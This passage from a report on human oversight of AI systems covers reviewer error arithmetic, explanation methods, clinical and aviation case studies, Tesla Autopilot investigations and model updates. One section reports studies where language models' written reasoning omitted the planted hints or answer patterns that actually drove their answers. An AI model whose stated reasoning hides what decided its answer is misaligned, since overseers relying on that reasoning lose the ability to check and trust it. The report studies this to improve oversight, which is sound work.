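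The average combined two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at a task, people and AI together outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, they did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer. This pattern is a problem for oversight, since organisations often buy a system because it outperforms their staff. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that the people whose imperfections the system is meant to overcome then oversee it.

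Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found a similar pattern. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison. AI agents searched for and read the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may well be wrong. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task. This is a correlation across very different experiments, but it fits the 2024 paper's suggestion that the AI should do only the parts it does clearly better.

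One exception is *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question answering in which teams of people and AI were right 81.7% of the time. People alone were right little more than a third of the time, and picking the best AI on the team for each question would have given a score of about three quarters. Only 7.7% of the teams' final answers differed from both AIs' proposals, so people seem to have contributed mostly by choosing well between the AIs' answers.

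### When review removes more errors than it adds

A short calculation shows why a competent reviewer can make a good system worse. Let *p* be the system's error rate, *d* the operator's detection rate and *f* her false override rate. Assume that whenever she changes a wrong output, it becomes right. She misses a share 1 − *d* of the errors, which leaves *p*(1 − *d*). She also spoils a share *f* of the correct outputs, which adds (1 − *p*)*f*. The error rate after review is therefore

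*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

This is lower than *p* only if *pd* > (1 − *p*)*f*, or in words, only if she corrects more outputs than she spoils.

Take 10,000 cases and an operator who catches half of the errors and wrongly changes 2% of the correct outputs.

| | System error rate 4% | System error rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 400 | 100 |
| Errors she corrects | 200 | 50 |
| Correct outputs she spoils | 192 | 198 |
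| Errors after review | 392 | 248 |

If the system is wrong in 4% of cases, the operator reads 10,000 cases for a net reduction of eight errors. At one minute per case, that is about 21 hours of work per error avoided. If the system is wrong in 1% of cases, she more than doubles the number of errors. Better detection alone would not fix this, because even if she caught all 100 of the system's errors, she would still introduce 198 by overriding correct decisions. At her current detection rate, she would have to bring her false override rate below about 0.5% to reduce errors overall.

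This operator's review breaks even at a system error rate of about 3.8%. A supplier who cuts the model's error rate from 4% to 1% can therefore make the nurse's review harmful instead of useful, even if the nurse works as before. Managers need estimates of *d* and *f* to know whether review helps or harms, and they can get them by planting known errors among correct outputs.

Telling the nurse to be more suspicious will not necessarily help. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) explain why using signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from noise. Here the signal is evidence that an output is wrong. Sensitivity is how well the operator can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias is how readily she reports an error on given evidence. A warning mainly changes her response bias, so she catches more errors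 but also spoils more correct outputs. To raise *d* without raising *f*, she needs greater sensitivity, which could come from better evidence or more skill, for example. Langer and colleagues apply the same analysis to unfair outputs, where someone must first choose a standard of fairness.

When errors are rare, a sensible operator needs strong evidence before she acts. At an error rate of 1%, correct outputs outnumber wrong ones 99 to 1. If changing a correct output does as much harm as leaving a wrong one, she should change an output only when the evidence is at least 99 times as likely if the output is wrong as if it is right. Under the theory's usual assumption (two bell curves of equal width), the operator in the example would change about 17 outputs in 10,000 and reduce the errors from 100 to about 94. She can do no better with her present sensitivity. A very low override rate may therefore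 reflect good judgement, although *Builder, Defender, Breaker* is surely right that an operator who never overrides a system known to make errors is not reviewing it.

The formula counts all mistakes as equally serious. In the 1% example the operator corrects 50 errors and spoils 198 outputs, so review still does more good than harm if the average error she corrects is more than about four times as serious as the average one she introduces. The formula also assumes that every correction is right, though she may replace one wrong score with another. It treats *d* and *f* as fixed, although a long run of correct outputs leads people to stop checking. It also leaves out delay, staff time, and purposes such as dignity and responsibility, for which an organisation might reasonably accept a few more errors.

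### How much to review

Reviewing every output makes sense when errors are common or serious and the operator has good evidence and enough time, provided her *f* is low.

Reviewing only selected cases can reduce errors even when reviewing every case increases them. Suppose that 50 of the triage model's 100 errors are among 500 children, an error rate of 10%, and the other 50 are among 9,500 adults. If the same nurse reviews only the children, she corrects 25 errors and spoils 9 correct scores. This leaves 84 errors in total, compared with 248 if she reviews every patient.

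In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was right about 73.3% of the time on its own, and people who saw its prediction for every statement were right 73.5% of the time. The researchers predicted that accuracy would reach 75.1% if the AI settled the cases where it was confident and people decided the rest, and a second experiment confirmed that this was the best policy. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, they estimate that the best division of work still leaves some statements to people but is only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

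Choosing which cases to send to a person also means finding those in which the person would do better than the AI. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this on questions ranging from general knowledge to spotting deception. The AI alone was right on 68.9% of the questions, and sending some to people according to stated confidence raised this to 69.3%. The AI was wrong and the human answer right on 8.9% of the questions, so perfect selection would have reached about 78%, but the AI's confidence did little to identify those questions. The participants came from an online panel, and specialists in their own field might have had more to add.

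An organisation can instead use a pilot to decide which AI answers can skip review. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) describes a method in which experts first judge the AI's answers to a set of pilot tasks. A statistical test then approves a rule for releasing answers without review only if the evidence shows, at a chosen confidence level, that the error rate among released answers is below a set limit. All other tasks go to an expert, and if no rule passes, every task does. On questions about financial reports with a 5% limit, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.5% to about 24% as expert judgements accumulated, leaving experts with about three quarters of the tasks. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. The guarantee holds only if the AI stays the same after the pilot, so an update means repeating the process.

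Accuracy alone does not predict how much review a system will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

When people review only the cases that an AI system flags, they miss the errors in the cases it passes. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached their target by reviewing flagged cases alone, while 25 reached it by combining this with ordinary review. Any selective review scheme should therefore include a random sample of the cases that the system passed.

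An audit by sample reviews only randomly chosen cases. It suits outputs that do little harm and are easy to reverse, and it is the natural way to notice a decline in the system's performance. If an auditor finds no errors in 300 randomly drawn scores, the true error rate is probably below 1%.

The remaining option is not to deploy the system, which is the right choice when errors are serious and nobody can catch them in time. The EDPS warns against treating oversight as a safety net that justifies deploying a defective system. It gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. Its providers relied on oncologists to catch the mistakes, but many of them lacked the time or understanding to challenge the system. Even accurate review can come too late, as when an officer corrects a system's mistake by releasing someone who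 has already been arrested.

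## Explaining to operators how the system works

The oncologists who could not challenge IBM's Watson lacked, among other things, a good mental model of it. A mental model is a person's picture of how something works, which they use to predict what it will do. A crude model can still be useful. Most drivers cannot explain fuel injection, but they know a car with an empty tank will stop.

A triage nurse gains more from knowing which inputs the system uses than from knowing how many layers its network has. If a colleague typed a pulse of 148 as 48, knowing that pulse is an input lets her trace the strange score to the typo in seconds.

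She should also know what the software's makers trained it to predict. If they used nurses' past scores, it will repeat those nurses' habits, including the bad ones. If they used hospital admission as a stand-in for urgency, it will tend to score severe allergic reactions too low, because these patients can die within minutes but often go home the same day after an injection.

The nurse also needs to know what information the software cannot access, such as grey skin or a daughter's remark that her mother is not normally confused. Finally, she needs to know when the software has stopped working and she must watch for sepsis herself. If the laboratory feed goes down, the sepsis alarm may not sound, and the screen then looks the same as it would for a patient without sepsis.

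An operator who knows how the system works can anticipate errors that nobody has recorded yet, but this knowledge does not replace a measured record of where the system fails.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX did not know how the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) worked, although it could counteract their control inputs. Boeing's engineers wrote its rules by hand, and the rules fit into a few sentences, so the pilots' ignorance was not due to the difficulty of explaining machine learning.

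*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, sets out those rules. MCAS acted only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps fully retracted. If a sensor's reading of the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

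On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The automated system MCAS pushed the nose down, and the pilots brought it back up. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting, and retracted them again. Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots did not fully counter the last few movements, and all 189 people on board died. The head of Indonesia's investigating committee said that neither the flight manual nor crew training had mentioned MCAS (PBS, *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia report finds*). If the pilots had known that extending the flaps stopped MCAS, they would have had a good reason to keep them extended.

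The pilots' mental model was probably wrong as well as incomplete. As Kahn and colleagues explain, Boeing's design philosophy made the pilot the final authority, whereas Airbus set hard limits on what a pilot could do. A 737 pilot could reasonably expect automation to yield when overridden, but MCAS activated again after pilots overrode it.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and deal with it. Its simulator tests reproduced the movement but not the sensor fault behind it. The NTSB found that the tests therefore left out the fault's other effects, including a shaking control column and warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Pilots on the accident flights had to interpret several symptoms at once, rather than the single one simulated.

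Better information might not have been enough. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a crew with the same fault and the same manual cut power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. In March 2019, after the first crash had made MCAS public, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 apparently used the same cutout switches. The aircraft was still nose-heavy, and they seem to have turned the motor back on, after which MCAS acted again. All 157 people on board died. Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). Missing information was one of several causes, but adding a page to the manual would have been an easy way to remove it.

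### Kinds of explanation for learned systems

Developers can't simply print a learned system's rules in a manual, so they often explain its individual outputs instead. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the output. An operator such as a nurse may find a faithful explanation useless, or be strongly persuaded by an unfaithful one.

According to a survey cited in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the two most common kinds of explanation in dermatology are heatmaps and examples of similar images. A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. Grad-CAM, a standard method, calculates how strongly the score for that answer depends on activity in a late layer of the network, then maps the result back onto the image. For software that reads tables, the equivalent is a list showing how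 each input affected the score, for example that temperature raised the urgency and age lowered it.

Heatmaps are calculated from the network's own numbers, so they have some connection to its computation, but they leave most of it out. Colour over the left lung does not show whether the network responded to fluid, a rib or a mark on the film. For some methods, even that connection is doubtful. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and found that some methods still produced much the same heatmap, although Grad-CAM passed this test.

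An operator may instead see earlier cases that resemble the present one. Software typically finds them by comparing the network's internal representations of the cases. The matches show which cases the network treats as alike, but an ordinary classifier does not reach its answer by looking up old cases. The choice of matches also matters. Xu and colleagues showed only images with the same label as the prediction, so someone looking at a harmless mole that the AI had misclassified as melanoma saw similar-looking melanomas. Similar-looking harmless moles would have been more useful.

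A surrogate rule is a simple rule fitted to imitate a complicated model. To explain one triage score, software can make thousands of copies of the patient's record with small changes, such as a higher pulse or a lower age, and collect the model's score for each. It then fits a short rule to the results, and the nurse reads "score 2 because temperature is above 38.5 and pulse above 110". The rule describes how the model scores patients similar to this one, not how it calculates the score, and quite different rules may fit almost as well. Developers can measure how often the rule and the model agree, but even 95% agreement can mislead. If the model is wrong about 5% of patients, they may be the same unusual patients for whom the rule and the model disagree, and the nurse would then be reading a sensible rule that the model did not follow.

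A language model can also explain a result in writing. In the dermatology study, one network classified the skin image and a separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote reasons for the classification. Because GPT-4V was justifying another system's answer, its text could not report the classifier's computation. GPT-4V rarely invented signs of disease, but it often interpreted ambiguous ones to fit the label. For example, when the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V justified the label by noting that the mole's two halves did not match.

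When a model writes out its steps before answering, the answer depends partly on those steps, but the steps may leave out what decided it. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the right option was always "A". The models became more likely to pick "A" on new questions, and gave plausible reasons that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic planted hints in questions for newer models that reason at length. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

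Readings of internal activations, the numbers that pass through a network as it processes a case, come closest to the computation. Researchers can record activations for many cases and train a small detector, called a probe, to recognise the pattern that goes with an idea such as infection. The nurse might see this as a gauge labelled "infection". The label is the researchers' interpretation of real measurements, and a network can represent infection without using it in the score. To test whether the network uses it, a researcher has to change the pattern and see whether the score changes, which a nurse cannot do at the desk.

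### Heatmaps and biased predictions

Regulators have hoped that explanations would help people notice when a system uses the wrong evidence. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from ordinary models, and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps as explanations. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

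| AI predictions | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to biased predictions (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may therefore have helped modestly, but even the top of that range is well short of the full loss.

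Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To use this clue, a doctor has to see that the colour marks bone, remember that low bone density is a sign of age, and suspect that the model is using age as a shortcut. Even then, she knows only that the prediction is unreliable, and still has to work out for herself whether the patient has pneumonia.

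### When checking becomes cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. They think people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by being right, so an explanation that doesn't reduce the effort gives people no more reason to check.

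They tested this in five studies with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI, usually set to be right 80% of the time, suggested an exit. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the mistake.

The highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions on small and medium mazes, but on large ones (50 squares by 50) people accepted fewer with it. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same route but did not help, presumably because they are hard to follow through a maze. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent,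 which fits the idea that they were weighing effort against reward.

These results are compatible with those of Jabbour and colleagues, because a maze route that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right. A heatmap of a chest X-ray doesn't prove a diagnosis in this way, and few medical explanations can be as complete as a maze route. Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to highlights that give only part of the reason for a prediction.

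### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Written explanations from language models make the problem more pressing because they are easy to read. Xu and colleagues asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles with help from an AI that was right on 10 of every 12 images. Each participant saw either one kind of explanation or only the AI's prediction with a confidence figure.

| Explanation | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when it was wrong |
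|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written text | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Overall, written text helped these participants more than it harmed them compared with a bare prediction, and on these figures it would do so whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. However, it was the worst of the four if the aim is for operators to catch errors.

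The same study gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Wrong AI predictions hardly lowered their accuracy, whatever explanation came with them, and Xu and colleagues credit the doctors' expertise. This is only partly convincing, because without AI the doctors' first answer was right just 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. Better evidence for the role of expertise is that 320 medical students who did the same task deferred to the AI more than the doctors did. In the terms of the maze studies, checking takes less effort for an expert. The lead author explains in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that an expert can test an explanation against existing knowledge, while for a less experienced person the explanation may become part of the evidence.

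In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, with or without advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's mistakes.

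Their figures on those mistakes do not support this well. When the diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the brief answer. They also accepted 94.0% of the correct diagnoses that came with faulty step-by-step reasoning, which does not suggest that they checked the reasoning closely. Part of the gain may have come from GPT-4's own accuracy, which was 80% when it wrote out its steps and 75% when it did not. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but disappeared when the researchers kept only cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

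A list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons did worse. Radiologists followed its top suggestion 80.0% of the time when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete and discourages people from considering alternatives.

Most of the evidence on operators using interpretability tools concerns heatmaps and similar displays, and it is mixed. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further improvement was not significant. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. AI predictions cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7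 days, and adding explanations cut it to 14.3 days. The further reduction was again not significant, but a study of ten people could detect only a large effect.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) found that adding explanations to AI predictions raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, although 20 of them did worse. None of these experiments gave operators readings of internal activations, so they offer no evidence that a nurse could use such a reading to catch an error.

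### Checking the answer for less than redoing it

The experiments suggest that an explanation helps if it lets the operator verify the answer with less effort than redoing the task, and a buyer can apply this test to any product. For example, a nurse might need four minutes to reassess a patient, but if a score of 2 comes with the note "pulse 148, monitor reading at 02:51", she can check that reading in ten seconds.

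Such a check can expose some wrong answers. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a case from the trial by Qazi and colleagues. A woman's symptoms and blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, an autoimmune disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited an electrical muscle test that the physicians had never received. A quick look through the file would have exposed the mistake, but people do not always make even quick checks. Across the six cases, physicians with access to flawed suggestions averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who had only accurate ones.

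The check must also give different results for right and wrong answers. A wrong route through the maze always crossed a wall. A heatmap colours some part of the image whether the diagnosis is right or wrong, and images chosen because they share the predicted label will always seem to confirm that label.

Checking the stated reasons for an answer does not always check the answer itself. "Score 4: pulse and blood pressure normal" may be true of the grey, sweating man in the emergency department. The explanation omits his skin because the software has no input for it, and the nurse will know to look only if her mental model of the software includes that fact. Supervisors of AI agents have a similar problem. A link from "all tests passed" to the test log lets an operator verify that statement quickly, but if she has to read every changed file to learn whether the tests covered the change, the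 explanation has saved her very little work.

Operators' opinions are a poor guide to whether an explanation helps them. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), intensive care doctors' ratings of how useful explanations were did not match the explanations' influence on their prescriptions. A hospital would learn more by having nurses check a mix of right and wrong scores, with and without the explanation, and measuring how long they take and how many wrong scores they accept.

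Some outputs cannot be verified when the operator receives them. If software predicts that a patient will develop sepsis within twelve hours, the nurse can check the readings behind the prediction, but nobody can yet check the prediction itself. A persuasive explanation may only make her more confident in the prediction.

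## Telling operators when the system is likely to succeed or fail

A triage nurse who cannot check a prediction can still know how often the software has been right about similar patients. Suppliers often give her only an overall accuracy figure, which may be far higher than the software's accuracy for those patients.

### What one accuracy figure hides

Suppose the supplier tested the triage model on 1,000 patients and it scored 950 correctly. Of the 1,000 patients, 100 were taking beta blockers, common heart drugs that slow the pulse. Bleeding or infection usually makes the pulse race, but beta blockers can mask that sign, and the software has no record of a patient's medicines.

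| Patients | Number | Scored correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking beta blockers | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 890 | 98.9% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The 95% figure is correct on average, but it is much too high for patients on beta blockers and a little too low for everyone else. Patients on beta blockers are a tenth of the total but account for 40 of the 50 errors, and the nurse can identify them by asking what tablets they take.

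The average also depends on the mix of patients. At a hospital where 30% of patients take beta blockers, the same software would be right only about 87% of the time.

### Finding the success conditions

Finding a system's success conditions takes five steps, and a buyer can ask the supplier for the results of each.

The developer starts by writing down the intended inputs and setting. Carmakers call this the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions they designed a system for. For the triage model, it might be adults in an emergency department with vital signs less than ten minutes old. The description should also state what the software does outside those limits. For a four-year-old, showing no score is safer than showing one and relying on a warning in the manual.

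The next tests measure accuracy by subgroup and by site. Users want these results. A participant in *EUCA* (2021), a study of how lay people want AI explained, said that a breakdown by road and weather would show "how often I should be confident in rainy days". Results for small subgroups are imprecise, though. If the software is right about 12 of 20 patients, its true accuracy for that group could plausibly be anything from 36% to 81%. With 60 of 100, the range is about 50% to 70%. A tester who looks at 40 subgroups will probably find one or two that do badly by chance, so any suspicious result needs to be confirmed on new patients.

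Where a system is used matters because sites differ in ways nobody thought to record. In March 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise hit the back of an articulated bus. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by a former safety adviser to the US road safety regulator, Cruise blamed a model that estimated the position of the bus's rear from the size of an ordinary bus. The model also rejected laser readings that had located the bus correctly. A fleet that does well in one city may therefore do worse in another with different buses.

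The developer then has to describe the failures in words that an operator can recognise. A nurse can recognise "patients on beta blockers" but not a region defined by the network's internal numbers. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) show one way to search for such descriptions. They took a model that predicted people's incomes, marked each prediction as right or wrong, and trained a decision tree to predict the mark. A decision tree sorts cases into groups using a series of simple questions (over 50? works full time?), so each group has a description and an error rate.

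Behzad and colleagues' tree was ten levels deep and had 517 nodes, too many to show anyone. It distinguished the model's right predictions from its wrong ones only 66% of the time in a balanced set, where guessing would achieve 50%. Many of the model's errors evidently had no simple description. The method might do better with different data, because they trained the tree on the same cases as the model. The model was 90% accurate on those cases and 80% on new ones, so its errors on new cases may be of other kinds. A hospital copying the method should train the tree on data from patients who were not in the model's training data.

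A good description of where an AI fails can help people catch those errors, but this depends on the task. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested short written descriptions of this kind. People could tell two kinds of woodpecker apart by themselves, did significantly worse when they saw the AI's wrong answers, and recovered when they also read that the AI confused the two. This is probably because they already had the skill and needed only a reason to use it. With satellite images, the descriptions made no difference to overall accuracy. In another task they raised it, but mainly because people followed the AI more on ordinary cases.

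Descriptions cover failures that someone has already found. For the rest, the system needs a way to detect inputs unlike its training data. The simplest check compares each value with the range seen in training, and would stop a system trained only on adults from scoring a child. Unusual combinations of ordinary values are harder to catch. One common method measures how far the network's internal representation of a new case is from those of the nearest training cases, and raises an alert above a set distance. The developer might choose that distance so that 1% of ordinary patients trigger an alert.

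A system may handle an unfamiliar input correctly and make a dangerous mistake on a familiar one. A pulse of 80 is an ordinary reading even when the patient is bleeding and on beta blockers, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would give no warning, and the nurse needs the written description as well.

The developer has to repeat all this after every update, and the hospital should ask for new tests when it changes its monitors or starts treating a different mix of patients.

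### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot shows what can happen when a company defines the intended conditions for a system but lets drivers use it outside them. Autopilot steers within a lane and controls speed, and the driver has to supervise it throughout. Kahn and colleagues recount that in its first fatal US crash, in 2016, Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer crossing the road from a bright sky. The NTSB found in 2017 that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, and recommended that carmakers build in limits to prevent this. In its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), the NTSB was still asking for better oversight of systems that may operate outside the conditions they were designed for.

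In 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating crashes at emergency scenes involving Tesla's Autopilot. Most had happened after dark, at scenes with emergency vehicle lights, flares, an illuminated arrow board or road cones, according to the agency's report, quoted in *NHTSA Resumes Inquisition of Tesla Autopilot* (The Truth About Cars, 2021). A driver could use this description by taking over whenever she sees flashing lights at night. But NHTSA selected these crashes because they happened at emergency scenes, so we can't tell from them how much worse Autopilot performed there than elsewhere.

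The investigation grew to cover 956 crashes, Quartz reported. When NHTSA closed it in April 2024, it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The agency had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. NHTSA immediately opened a new inquiry into whether the software update from Tesla's December 2023 recall worked, because updated cars had also crashed and the agency's preliminary tests had raised concerns.

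A later investigation concerns how the car itself detects bad conditions. Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also requires a watchful driver. It relies on cameras, which fog or low sun can blind, and its software should detect this and alert the driver. In October 2024 NHTSA began to examine crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, which typically comes before a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA listed nine crashes, one of them fatal.

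Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's findings on the crashes it had reviewed. Tesla's system either did not detect that its cameras' visibility was poor or gave no alert until immediately before impact. It also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Telling drivers to avoid poor visibility would solve only part of the problem. A driver can see fog, but she cannot judge how much sun glare will blind a camera, so she depends on the car to warn her early enough to act.

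NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), shows that the agency was still gathering evidence in July 2026. By then it had closed a separate investigation into sudden braking for no visible reason, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but it said that closing the case did not rule out a defect. In November, Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) used federal filings, parts of which the public cannot see, to report further deaths.

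A system reported as engaged during a crash did not necessarily cause it. These counts also do not include the miles driven in each condition. An investigator would need those miles as well as the crash counts to build the equivalent of the beta blocker table for fog, darkness or sun glare.

### What to show with each output

Even if the hospital knows where its triage model does badly, it still has to decide what to show the nurse. Behzad and colleagues compared several options in an experiment with 272 US adults recruited online. Participants read a table of facts about a person, such as age, education and weekly hours of work, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, they judged 40 for a bonus and learned after each one whether they were right. One group worked alone. The other four saw an AI's answer, which was wrong in eight of the 40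 cases, and three of these groups also saw information about the AI's performance.

| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Answer, and a statement that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Answer, and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Answer, and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

The AI's accuracy on similar people came from the decision tree, and participants saw it next to the AI's overall accuracy of 80%. People did not do significantly better than working alone when they saw only the AI's answer, or the answer with its overall accuracy. They did improve significantly when they were shown the AI's confidence, with about 1.8 more correct answers out of 40, or its accuracy on similar people, with about 1.4 more.

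These gains are small, and the statistical evidence for them is not strong. A single test across all five groups falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p is about 0.06). The 2.5-point gap between people who saw the AI's accuracy on similar cases and those who saw only its answer could also be due to chance.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) later presented the experiment to a medical audience and used it to recommend designs and training for clinical software. The abstract correctly reports that stating the system's overall accuracy did not help and that showing its performance on similar past cases did. It omits that confidence scores helped at least as much. It also describes the similar-case figure as "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident", but the original data support this only weakly, and only in comparison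 with confidence scores.

Behzad and colleagues chose the eight wrong answers so that four came with a suitably low figure and four with a misleadingly high one. When the figure was low, people who saw the AI's accuracy on similar cases had 45% lower odds of following the wrong answer than people who saw the answer alone. A high figure of either kind made people more likely to follow the wrong answer than no figure did. Their odds of following it were about 1.9 times as great with accuracy on similar cases and 2.8 times as great with confidence scores, but the difference between the two kinds of figure was not significant.

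Over all eight errors, the two effects roughly cancelled out. Neither figure significantly changed how often people followed wrong answers, so the detection rate stayed about the same. Both made people more willing to follow right answers, so the false override rate fell. In real use, the balance would depend on how often the system shows a high figure when it is wrong, which a hospital can measure on its own patients.

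The participants were not professionals, and guessing incomes is very different from triage, but the experiment still gives a hospital little reason to expect much from a notice that the software is 95% accurate. A notice that it is right for 60% of patients on beta blockers is more useful to the nurse because it includes a reason, and she can respond by asking about bleeding. The experiment did not test whether including a reason helps, because participants saw only a percentage for "similar individuals" and did not learn what made them similar.

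### Updates that introduce new errors

When a system is updated, what an operator has learned about where it fails may no longer hold. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses a system that is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital. After a year she knows that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and she goes on trusting its predictions for them.

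Online workers played a game that tested the idea. An AI labelled objects as defective or not, and was right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the right answer computed, which earned nothing. Accepting every label would also earn nothing on average, so workers made money only by learning where the AI failed, for example on blue squares.

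Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the update only removed errors, so the AI still failed on small blue squares but now got large ones right. These workers did better than they would have without the update. For others, the update introduced new errors, and they did worse than they would have without it because they had to relearn when the AI failed.

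Their scores eventually settled, but these workers saw the result of every decision immediately. A nurse who seldom hears what happened to her patients would need much longer to notice the change. However, the game's errors followed a clear rule that workers could learn. A nurse may have had a less exact understanding of when her system fails, so the change might disrupt her less.

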